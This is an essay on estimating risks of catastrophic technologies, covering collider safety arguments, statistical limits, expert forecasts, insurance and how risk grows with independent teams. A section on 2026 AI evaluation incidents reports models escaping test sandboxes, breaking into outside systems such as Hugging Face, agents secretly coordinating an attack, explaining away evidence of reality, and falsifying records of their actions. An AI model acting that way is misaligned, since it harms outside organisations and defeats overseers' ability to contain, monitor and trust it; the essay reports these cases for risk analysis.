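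Their main case against strangelets was theoretical, but they also calculated limits from the Moon's survival through 4.5 billion years of bombardment by cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected to how they described these limits. On their more cautious assumptions, the chance of destroying the Earth in ten years of running was below about one in 10,000, which they had called a comfortable margin of error. After he complained, they reworked the calculation, lowered the limit to about one in 100,000 and withdrew the reassuring words. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Kent notes that even the revised limit, multiplied by a world population of six billion, allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the controversy, gives both limits as twice as high, at one in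 5,000 and one in 50,000.

Kent stresses that a limit of this kind is not an estimate. The Moon's survival shows that the risk is unlikely to be above a certain level, but the true risk may be far lower or zero. A second group of physicists made a different mistake and treated their limit as showing more safety than it did. They derived a limit of two in a billion per year and wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. Over that period, their limit would be consistent with a chance of about 63 per cent that the machine destroyed the Earth.

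Ord and colleagues count around 30 steps in this second group's argument. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing, which is far larger than the risk it was supposed to rule out.

They then turned to the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, was about to start. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the machine. With 6.5 billion people alive, the total risk would have to stay below about 1.5 in ten million. If only one safety argument in 10,000 of similar quality had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster if the LHC's argument was flawed would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Ord and colleagues saw no reason to assume the chance was that low without further work, and concluded that CERN's safety report should not settle the question.

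Physicists were far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write that report, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. If the formula is right, it makes no practical difference whether the calculation gives 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

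### The cosmic-ray reply

The physicists have a better argument than a very small probability. Cosmic rays have already produced collisions like the LHC's many times, and the Earth has survived. The LHC's designers planned about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two largest detectors. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays of at least equivalent energy have struck the Earth since it formed, which amounts to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. The equivalent figure is about a billion programmes for the Sun and about 10³¹ for all the stars in the visible universe.

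If collisions in a particle collider could make something deadly, cosmic rays would have made it too, whatever it was. This argument does not require physicists to understand black holes or strange matter, and it covers some dangers that nobody has thought of, which few safety arguments can do.

The cosmic-ray argument has a gap, however. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so anything it creates flies onward at close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. The LHC collides two beams head-on, so some of its products could move slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold them. Earlier papers did not treat this as a danger because they assumed that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Most physicists accept that it would, but nobody had observed the effect.

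Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged ones are harmless. A neutral one made the same way might escape. The known processes that could remove a black hole's charge rely on much the same physics as evaporation, so it would be strange for a black hole to be both neutral and stable, but Giddings and Mangano considered that case anyway.

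The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 200 ångströms (20 billionths of a metre), a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the solar system reached its natural end. If it is more than about 15 ångströms, growth could be faster, but then cosmic rays would have produced black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars. These stars are dense enough to stop even a neutral black hole, and the trapped black holes would have consumed them long ago. Yet astronomers observe such stars that are at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one argument applies whatever the distance is.

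Ord and colleagues praise this structure. The argument about dense stars matters only if the theory of evaporation is wrong, so it reduces the risk in exactly the case where the earlier argument fails. They still want someone to estimate the chance that all the arguments fail together. The LHC has since run for years without harm, but this does little to settle the disagreement, because a machine with a one in a million chance of destroying the Earth would almost certainly have run without harm too.

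The formula is harder to use for most technologies than it was for colliders, because nobody writes a safety report on a hazard they have not noticed. In 1928, for example, nobody had written an argument that CFCs would not harm the ozone layer. An assessor could instead let A stand for the claim that the assessment has covered every serious danger. Past cases give some idea of how often that claim is false, but not of how often an overlooked danger turns out to be a catastrophe, since none has yet.

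### Counting trials without a catastrophe

Statisticians have a simple method for putting an upper limit on the probability of an event that has never happened. If something has a chance p of happening in each trial, the chance of getting through n independent trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If 1,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, a doctor can be 95 per cent confident that the side effect occurs in fewer than three patients in 1,000.

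The rule shows how much of the cosmic-ray case depends on distant stars. The Earth has survived the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes, so the upper limit on the risk from one more is three in 100,000, or up to about 195,000 expected deaths among 6.5 billion people. Including the Sun lowers the limit to about three in a billion, and including the stars of the visible universe makes it negligible.

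The rule gives much weaker limits when applied to technology in general. Suppose people have introduced 300 major technologies and none has caused a catastrophe. The upper limit on the risk from each new technology is then 1 per cent. If the true risk were that high, the next 100 technologies would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe. The same record is also consistent with no risk at all. Counting the 81 years since 1945 instead of technologies gives a limit of almost 4 per cent a year, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between the two counts.

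A statistician who wants an estimate rather than a limit has to assume something about the risk before looking at the record. Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every value from zero to one is equally likely. After 300 uneventful trials, it gives a one in 302 chance of catastrophe in the next. But few people would think beforehand that an ordinary invention is as likely to carry a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe as a 1 per cent chance, and other starting assumptions give different estimates.

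A more serious difficulty is that the rule requires trials of the same sort. Physicists worked hard to show that cosmic-ray collisions resemble collisions in the LHC, and they had to write a new paper when someone noticed that the products of the two would move at different speeds. Nobody has done comparable work for inventions. A long record of harmless kitchen appliances is poor evidence that the first engineered organism able to reproduce outside a laboratory will be safe. The record of older technologies will understate the risk if newer technologies can do more damage, and overstate it if testing and regulation have improved.

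Some trials are also unfinished. In 1970, after 40 years of use, a statistician would have counted CFCs as a success. Technologies adopted in the past few decades may be in the same position, so there are fewer completed trials than technologies in use.

### Survivors reading their own history

Earth's survival is also weak evidence of safety because nobody would be here to record it if a cosmic ray had destroyed the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argue that physicists who inferred safety from the planet's long history had overlooked this. Even if catastrophes sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would still find that their own planet had survived.

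The solution is to look for evidence of catastrophes that people would have survived to observe. None of the other planets, from Mercury to Neptune, has collapsed into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. If one had, astronomers would detect its mass from its gravitational pull on the remaining planets.

This check does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would arrive as fast as the light that could warn of it. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before their part of space was destroyed, but the Earth formed rather late. By comparing its date with a model of when habitable planets form, they concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once in about a billion years.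 The Brookhaven report suggested that natural events would trigger any such disaster at least 1,000 times as often as a collider, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the collider risk below one in a trillion a year.

By then RHIC had been running for five years on a safety argument with this gap, which Ord and colleagues cite as a real example of a flawed expert argument. The corrected argument has its own weak points, including the model of planet formation. It also does not help with most technology. Tegmark and Bostrom say that their limit does not cover disasters that become possible only after people develop something, such as an engineered microbe, because these have no natural equivalent.

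*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extended the concern to any record of past disasters. If 100 worlds each have a 50 per cent chance of a huge volcanic eruption that only one population in ten survives, then on average 50 worlds will have no eruption and 5 will survive one. Of the 55 worlds that still have people, about 9 per cent will have an eruption in their past. People who took that figure as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows without limit as the chance of surviving an eruption falls towards zero, so a history without disasters seems worthless as evidence against the risk of one that would have killed everyone.

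Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the idea that this biases estimates from history. The dispute is about whether people may count their own survival as evidence. Suppose they know only that the chance of an eruption was either 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and they find no trace of one. A clean record had a probability of 0.5 in the dangerous case and 0.99 in the safe case, so it favours safety by about two to one. If they instead take their survival for granted and compare only worlds that still have people, the probabilities become about 0.91 and 0.999, and the record favours safety by only 1.1 to one. The record loses almost all its value as evidence, but only because this comparison ignores the fact that a safe world was more likely to leave survivors.

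The online essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* imagines a planet where catastrophes never kill everyone but sometimes turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still had a blue sky could estimate the rate of catastrophes from their history in the ordinary way, with no special correction. The essay also argues that the anthropic shadow appears only if people choose a particular group of observers and regard themselves as a random member of it, and that the shadow disappears under a rival approach that largely avoids this choice. A defender of the shadow would have to explain why being dead is different from living under a green sky. The obvious difference is that nobody can discover that they are dead, but it is unclear why that should change what the living can infer.

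Whether Ćirković and colleagues are right matters less for hidden technological hazards than for asteroids. They concentrate on natural disasters, and even if they are right, observer selection hides only events that leave few or no observers. A catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold would kill 15 per cent of humanity and leave the rest to record it. The absence of any such technological catastrophe from the history books is therefore evidence that the risk is low, though there have been too few comparable trials for it to be strong evidence.

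### Asking experts

Where there are few trials to count, people rely on judgement. The best-known estimate comes from *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, who helped devise the flawed-argument formula. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from unforeseen human-made causes at one in 30. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a collapse from which people never recover, so most events at Bostrom's threshold would not qualify. He gives engineered pandemics the same one in 30, and nuclear war only one in 1,000. He warns that any of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low, so the chance for unforeseen causes could be anywhere from one in 90 to one in 10.

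One can reasonably argue for a figure well above zero. A list of the gravest dangers written in 1920 would probably have left out engineered pandemics and AI, and few people would have included nuclear war, so today's list is very probably incomplete too. But none of those three dangers has yet caused a catastrophe, so the comparison doesn't show how dangerous the missing items are.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 experts debated the risks of the coming century. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2023) reports the results. The median forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6 per cent. For a disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median forecaster gave 9 per cent and the median expert 20 per cent.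 Months of discussion and payments for good arguments did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

The tournament provides no clean estimate of unforeseen risk to compare with Ord's. Subtracting the named causes from these totals is unreliable, because medians from different questions do not have to add up and different experts answered on each subject. For extinction, the experts gave 3 per cent to AI, 1 per cent to engineered pathogens and about half a per cent to nuclear war, which leaves about 1.5 per cent. For the smaller disaster, their figures for the three causes add up to 23 per cent, more than their total of 20, so the same subtraction gives a negative number.

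An expert's estimate can also rest on very little evidence. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found nothing in the published analysis of atmospheric ignition that would yield such a figure. When he asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

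Weather forecasters can learn whether their probabilities are accurate because they make thousands of forecasts and see the results. A forecast about the whole century has only one result, and if that result is a catastrophe, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, someone who put the risk at one in 30 and someone who put it at one in 3,000 will both look right, since the first gave a safe century a probability of about 97 per cent and the second almost 100 per cent.

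Accuracy on short-range questions is a partial test of the longer forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that the forecasters and the experts had been about equally accurate on questions with answers by then, which gives no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100. Both groups had underestimated how soon some advances would come. The forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. People who misjudge a capability they were asked about are unlikely to do better at anticipating one that no question mentioned.

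### Insurance and invented disasters

Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, but their prices can still leave out a hazard that other insurers already recognise. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that American and Canadian life insurers generally turned away asbestos workers. Yet for decades afterwards other insurers sold liability cover to asbestos manufacturers without charging for the many claims that eventually came. Those claims accounted for a large part of the nearly £8 billion that Lloyd's of London lost between 1988 and 1992.

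Before September 2001, most American commercial property policies covered terrorism at no extra charge because insurers were not thinking about the risk. The attacks that month cost insurers more than $30 billion. Many of them then excluded terrorism, and in 2002 Congress had to promise public money to bring the coverage back.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares how insurers have priced cyber attacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and discusses what they could do for advanced AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, but he sets out the difficulties. Insurers sometimes underprice their policies to win customers, and ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophic losses. Companies also have little reason to buy enough cover, because they cannot pay out more than they own. The largest risks may therefore have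 no market price from which to estimate them. Trout thinks governments would have to require cover for AI catastrophes, preferably from a specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

The terrorism programme also produced a method for pricing events that have never happened. The American government describes imaginary attacks in detail and asks insurers to estimate their losses from them. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the south-west.

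*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this regularly for advanced AI. One team would write detailed accounts of catastrophes that have not happened. Insurance underwriters would separately estimate how likely each one is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the cycle would start again.

An insurer's standard model adds up the losses from each event in a period, so the underwriter has to know how often events occur and how large their losses tend to be. The underwriter can't work out either for an event that nobody has described, which is why the writers are needed. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Analysts who rely on history price only the ones that have happened. Each round of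 writing moves a few more from the unimagined group into the imagined one, and in the researchers' mathematical model the resulting estimates are better than those from history alone. Carpenter and colleagues also expect the exercise to calm some fears, because a writer who has to explain every step of a disaster may find that one of them doesn't work.

The underwriters would have no claims data, however, so their probabilities would again be expert judgements, and just as hard to test. Detail can also mislead. Psychologists have found that people often judge a specific story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) uses scenarios for a more modest purpose, to stop people from treating the future as a continuation of the past. Scenarios used this way do not need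 probabilities.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method cannot remove the deepest uncertainty, which is how much remains in the unimagined group. One rough clue is how much the scenarios from separate teams overlap. The list may be nearly complete if teams keep writing the same few scenarios, but not if every new team adds some that the others missed. Even then, teams that learned the same science can all miss the same thing. In 1928, ten panels of chemists might have agreed on every danger of CFCs they could think of, but none would have mentioned the ozone layer.

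## How risk adds up across independent teams

Under Premise 4, each additional independent team adds to the chance of a catastrophe. How much it adds depends on whether the teams fail separately or together. Two technologies that look equally risky with five teams can therefore differ greatly in risk with fifty.

### When teams fail separately

Suppose each team has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that what happens to one team has no bearing on the others. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, all n teams get through the year safely with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and through T such years with probability (1 − p)ⁿᵀ. The chance of at least one catastrophe is whatever remains:

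P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵀ

Only the number of team-years, nT, matters, so 50 teams working for one year are as dangerous as 5 teams working for ten. When the total risk is small, it is roughly p × n × T, so doubling the number of teams nearly doubles it.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to explain why astronomers have found no other civilisations. Sotos, a physician, suggested that any advanced society will develop genetic engineering to cure disease, and that many people will then be able to end that society. He counted a society as ended when it could no longer send signals to other stars, which is a different threshold from Bostrom's.

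To get a rough idea of n, Sotos searched a database of medical papers. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million different author names appeared on papers about genetic techniques, and about 180,000 of them appeared on five or more. Sotos accepted that far fewer people were engineering organisms, but he thought a few innovations could quickly give 10,000 people the means to end civilisation. If each had a one in ten million chance of doing so each year, by malice or mistake, the total risk would reach 1 per cent in about ten years.

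The median survival time, the time at which the risk reaches 50 per cent, is about 0.7/(np) years. For a million people who each have a one in a billion chance, it is 700 years. This is the same as for the 10,000 people in the previous example, because there are a hundred times as many people but each has a hundredth of the risk, so np is unchanged.

Sotos could count authors, but he had no data on p because nobody has ended a civilisation this way. If the 10,000 people each had a one in a million chance instead of one in ten million, the median survival time would fall from 700 years to 70. His conclusion that humanity's median survival time is decades to centuries therefore depends on a value of p that he had to assume.

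Sotos also assumes that the danger persists, although a vaccine or another defence could reduce the number of people able to end civilisation to zero. He replies that biology may allow a million different attacks, each needing its own defence, and that a defence works only if people deploy it in time.

### When the number of teams grows

Sotos's main calculation keeps n fixed. When he let it grow by 1 per cent a year, a median survival time of 600 years fell to about 190. Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, consider much faster growth. If 100 teams each have a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the cumulative risk takes about a century to reach 10 per cent and 3,000 years to reach 95 per cent. They then start with one team and double the number every two years as equipment gets cheaper. In their table, the cumulative risk climbs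 from 1.4 per cent to 98.7 per cent within ten years. They call this period the "dangerous decade" and thought it could start in the 2020s. When they let p grow as well, the risk goes from about 2 per cent to near certainty in less than a year.

Their preprint is unfinished. It still contains their queries to each other and a row of question marks in place of one formula. The calculation also has two errors. The growth rate multiplies the number of teams by 2.7 every two years instead of 2. They also multiplied the latest number of teams by the whole period, as if all had been at work from the beginning. Sotos adds up the team-years correctly in his own version. With both errors corrected, the risk passes 95 per cent in about year 33 instead of year 19.

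The corrected risk still rises from 5 to 95 per cent in about 12 years, or six doublings. A different value of p would move this period earlier or later but hardly change its length. The rise is steep because growth is assumed to be exponential, so each doubling adds about as many team-years as all the earlier ones together. Shovelain and Turchin support that assumption with the falling price of reading DNA and rising enrolment in machine-learning courses. Those trends are evidence that more people can obtain the tools, but not that more people can cause a catastrophe with them. The number of states with nuclear weapons has doubled just over three times in 81 years, from one to nine.

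### One example, three kinds of hazard

Suppose either 5 or 50 teams use a new technology for ten years. The table gives the chance of a catastrophe under three assumptions about the hazard.

| Assumption | 5 teams | 50 teams | Limit as teams increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every team has its own 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year | 4.9% | 39.4% | 100% |
| There is an even chance that the technology is safe; if it is not, every team has a 0.2 per cent chance each year | 4.8% | 31.6% | 50% |
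| There is a 5 per cent chance that the first use, by anyone, is fatal | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The three hazards look almost the same with five teams, so a regulator who saw only that column could not tell how much harm 45 more teams would do.

In the top row, the risk comes only from execution, and each new team can make its own mistake. Five teams working for ten years make 50 team-years, so the chance of at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9 per cent. With fifty teams, there are 500 team-years and the chance is 39.4 per cent.

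In the middle row the average danger per team-year is still 0.1 per cent, but the technology is either safe for every team or dangerous for every team. The extra 45 teams add no risk if it is safe, but raise the risk of a catastrophe from 9.5 to 63.2 per cent if it isn't. After 500 team-years without a catastrophe, the chance that the technology is safe rises from 50 to 73 per cent.

Sotos is wrong that variation in p around the same average always makes survival less likely than his model suggests. It does when people know that some teams are more dangerous than others, though the effect is small. If one team in 50 had a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and the rest had none, the ten-year risk would be 40.1 per cent instead of 39.4. But when the uncertainty is about the technology, and so applies to every team at once, it lowers the total risk, in this example to 31.6 per cent.

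In the bottom row, the hazard depends only on the technology, as it would have if a nuclear explosion could ignite the air. Extra teams do not change whether the first use is fatal, but they make it likely to happen sooner, which leaves less time to check for the danger. If each team had a 10 per cent chance of being ready in any year, the chance of a first use within a year would be 41 per cent with five teams and 99.5 per cent with 50. The 5 per cent figure also assumes that at least one team uses the technology within the ten years.

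Most technologies combine these hazards, so a policy can greatly reduce one danger and leave another unchanged. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a single American government project to build advanced AI with lightly regulated development by private companies. They rate the risk of misuse as low with the single project and high with the companies, but the risk of losing control of the AI as high in both. These ratings are the judgement of two researchers who want a worldwide halt, but the contrast makes sense because a single project keeps the technology away from people who would misuse it without, by itself, making it controllable.

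### When separate teams share a weakness

Organisations can be legally independent and still depend on the same supplier, component or theory. A flaw in whatever they share can make all of them fail at once.

Suppose five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 4.9 per cent, and the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. If instead the only danger is a fault in a part that all five buy from one supplier, both chances are 1 per cent. Compared with independent failures, a common cause therefore lowers the risk of catastrophe when a single failure is enough to cause one, and greatly raises it when the world can absorb one failure but not five together.

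American maize farmers ran into the second problem in 1970, when a fungus destroyed about 15 per cent of the national crop. Many seed companies sold many varieties, but most of their hybrids carried the same inherited trait, which saved the work of removing the male flowers by hand. The trait also made the plants vulnerable to a new strain of the fungus. Researchers in the Philippines had reported the weakness in 1961.

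### The AI tests of 2026

More recently, in the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that models they were testing for hacking ability had acted on real computer systems outside the tests. The damage was far below the threshold for a catastrophe, but the cases show how separate teams can have similar failures.

The failures happened in several ways:

- In July, models in one of OpenAI's internal tests used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of their isolated environment. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.
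- Irregular, a company that tests models for their developers, left an internet connection open in tests that were supposed to have none. Semafor, a news site, reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests.
- The AI Security Institute, a British government body, had allowed internet access on purpose so that models could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the institute found 19 cases of models going beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. The institute had not told the models exactly how they could use the internet.
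- A test of a model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, had too permissive a list of allowed connections, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026).

Three large companies therefore had incidents that led back to one supplier, Irregular, which has about 45 staff according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had invented a business for models to attack and had not noticed that the name matched a real website. Models from more than one developer then attacked that website.

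Irregular says that its customers' disclosures all come from one test scenario and are not really separate incidents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which describes three incidents in three different scenarios. All three involved the open connection, but only one involved the matching name. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, points out that Irregular gave no total number of incidents.

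A common supplier does not fully explain the disclosed failures. EDRM warns against treating them as one repeated failure, because OpenAI's models had to break through a barrier, harming Hugging Face in the process, while the models in Irregular's tests faced no barrier. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* draws the same distinction and adds that a company that buys such a test depends heavily on equipment it cannot inspect.

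The models may be a second common cause. On 30 July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in its models, which had been told that they were in a simulation. Anthropic partly withdrew this in a later assessment, which found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers reran parts of the most worrying incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

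The later findings suggest that the hazard came partly from the technology, and not only from the failure to close the connection properly, as it first appeared. If the usual ways of training AI models encourage this recklessness, every new developer that uses them will produce models with the same weakness, however carefully it sets up its tests. The evidence for that is limited, because models differed even within one company. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer Anthropic models about 30 per cent.

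### How far anyone had foreseen it

Developers already knew that models sometimes break rules to finish a task. Anthropic had published milder examples of this, but says its testing before release "did not anticipate" these incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

Nobody foresaw the mistakes in the test set-up, although they could have. Irregular normally checks its invented names against real companies and websites, but its check missed this one. Anthropic says checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

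The attack on Hugging Face was harder to anticipate. OpenAI invited researchers from Redwood Research and from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to examine it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents (AI models that can act on a computer by themselves) and had meant to isolate them from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

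In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, lists five things she got wrong before the investigation. She had assumed that a few agents had broken out separately and were trying to steal the answers to their test. The investigation found large teams of agents, most of which were looking for information about how the test was scored. Cotra already knew about the attack when she made these mistakes, which suggests that its details would have been very hard to predict. But she is only one expert, and her surprise does not show that OpenAI could not have found the route between the agents. They communicated through a shared software store that, as METR understands it, nobody had designed to keep its users apart.

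### What extra teams add to safety

The formula counts only the harm another team can do. More teams can also make a technology safer by checking each other's work, building things differently, and having small accidents that warn the rest. If these benefits lower p quickly enough as n rises, the total risk can fall.

Checking helps most when reviewers make different mistakes. Two reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will both miss only one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated. If they miss flaws because they learned the same incomplete theory, the second reviewer may catch almost nothing new. Before the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, two separate methods of predicting the fallout both wrongly put the inhabited atolls outside the danger area.

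A reviewer also needs access and the freedom to publish. Adrian Kent could criticise the Brookhaven collider report because the physicists had published their reasoning. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had less freedom. Three of them worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR says it stands by its conclusions and that it disclosed in the report any other removals important to them. It also admits that it made some drafting and editing decisions partly because it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

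METR has since called for inquiries into the root causes of such incidents. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate Anthropic's incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to staff and a wider set of records.

Varied designs limit how much one flaw can destroy. If the maize growers had planted hybrids with different inherited traits, the fungus would have spared more of the crop. But variety adds risk when one failure is enough for a catastrophe, as with engineered viruses, any one of which could start a pandemic. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten unrelated designs has such a flaw is 9.6 per cent.

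Warnings from small accidents can cap the total risk. Suppose a fault causes 99 minor accidents for every catastrophe, and all the teams correct it after the first accident. The chance that the catastrophe comes first is then 1 per cent, whether there are 5 teams or 500. Extra teams only make the first accident happen sooner. The benefit is greatest when the teams share the fault. A shared fault can make many teams fail together, but one team's accident can also lead the rest to correct it. Correcting a mistake that only one team makes doesn't protect the others.

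In the AI incidents, one company's accident exposed failures that might otherwise have stayed hidden, including another of its own. OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. On 23 July Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins on 27 July, and on 29 July Irregular told OpenAI about another break-in by OpenAI's models.

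But the warning came only after the incidents it revealed. Anthropic also found a fourth break-in, from January, that its July search had missed because the search did not cover all the relevant records. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

A hazard with no minor form gives no warning. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, the first test would have done so without any smaller accident beforehand. Warnings also come too late when harm takes a long time to appear. More CFC manufacturers only meant more gas in the atmosphere by the time anyone saw a problem. Even a prompt and clear warning is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse before the Three Mile Island accident.

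Accidents can also become harder to see. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents had tried to alter the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records it examined contained false entries, all small. Cotra worries that later systems could hide their activity better, so the next warning might be less clear.

Shovelain and Turchin suggest that lesser catastrophes might halt technological progress before a worse one becomes possible, but they expect this to work only if the number of teams grows slowly. If it grows very quickly, many lesser catastrophes could happen at almost the same time and add up to a global one. Teams racing each other may also carry on despite the warning from a smaller accident.

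### More experiments without more organisations

The formula counts team-years as a convenient measure of how often people take a risk. If 50 laboratories share the experiments that five used to do, and do them equally well, the total risk stays the same. Automation can raise the risk without adding teams, since it lets one organisation run as many experiments as thousands of laboratories once did.

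Safety tests have already reached this scale. Irregular says that testing a model before release takes at least thousands of simulations, usually within two or three days. It reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of its 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 4 per cent for a company that did 1,000 runs and almost 99 per cent for one that did 100,000.

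AI agents that do scientific research could multiply experiments in the same way. A biology company that used them to design and test new organisms might count as one team but take as many risks each year as a whole industry does now. Limits on the number of organisations would not restrict this growth.

Counting every agent as a separate team would also be wrong. Four of Anthropic's six runs attacked the same target in the same scenario, so they were hardly independent trials. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a thousand copies may all make the same mistake. Copies can also work together. METR found that OpenAI's agents together achieved things that none could have managed alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The formula cannot represent this because it assumes that one team's actions don't affect the others.

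## Why the least cautious team decides

The formula for independent trials treats each team's chance of causing a catastrophe as fixed. In practice, teams choose whether to use a technology and how long to check it first, and one team's choice can determine the outcome for everyone. When teams disagree about a danger, the most optimistic one goes ahead, even if every team means well. When teams compete, careful ones may drop precautions to keep up with careless ones, even if they all agree about the danger.

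### When teams disagree

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth judges that the benefits exceed the costs and goes ahead, and the average global temperature falls by almost a degree. All twenty governments may want what is best for humanity and differ only in their estimates of what that is.

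In the accompanying model, an action has a true value V*, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents estimates this value and acts if the estimate is above zero. An estimate equals V* plus a random error, and the agents' errors are independent of each other. If F(x) is the chance that an error is below x, an agent correctly rejects a harmful action with probability F(−V*). The chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is

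P = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Suppose the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and V* is −1, so that the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single agent then acts wrongly 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts wrongly is about 50 per cent with four agents and 58 per cent with five, although no individual is more reckless. The table extends the calculation to worse actions and more agents.

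| True value of the action | 1 agent | 5 agents | 50 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 58% | over 99.9% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 11% | 68% |
| −3 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 6.5% |

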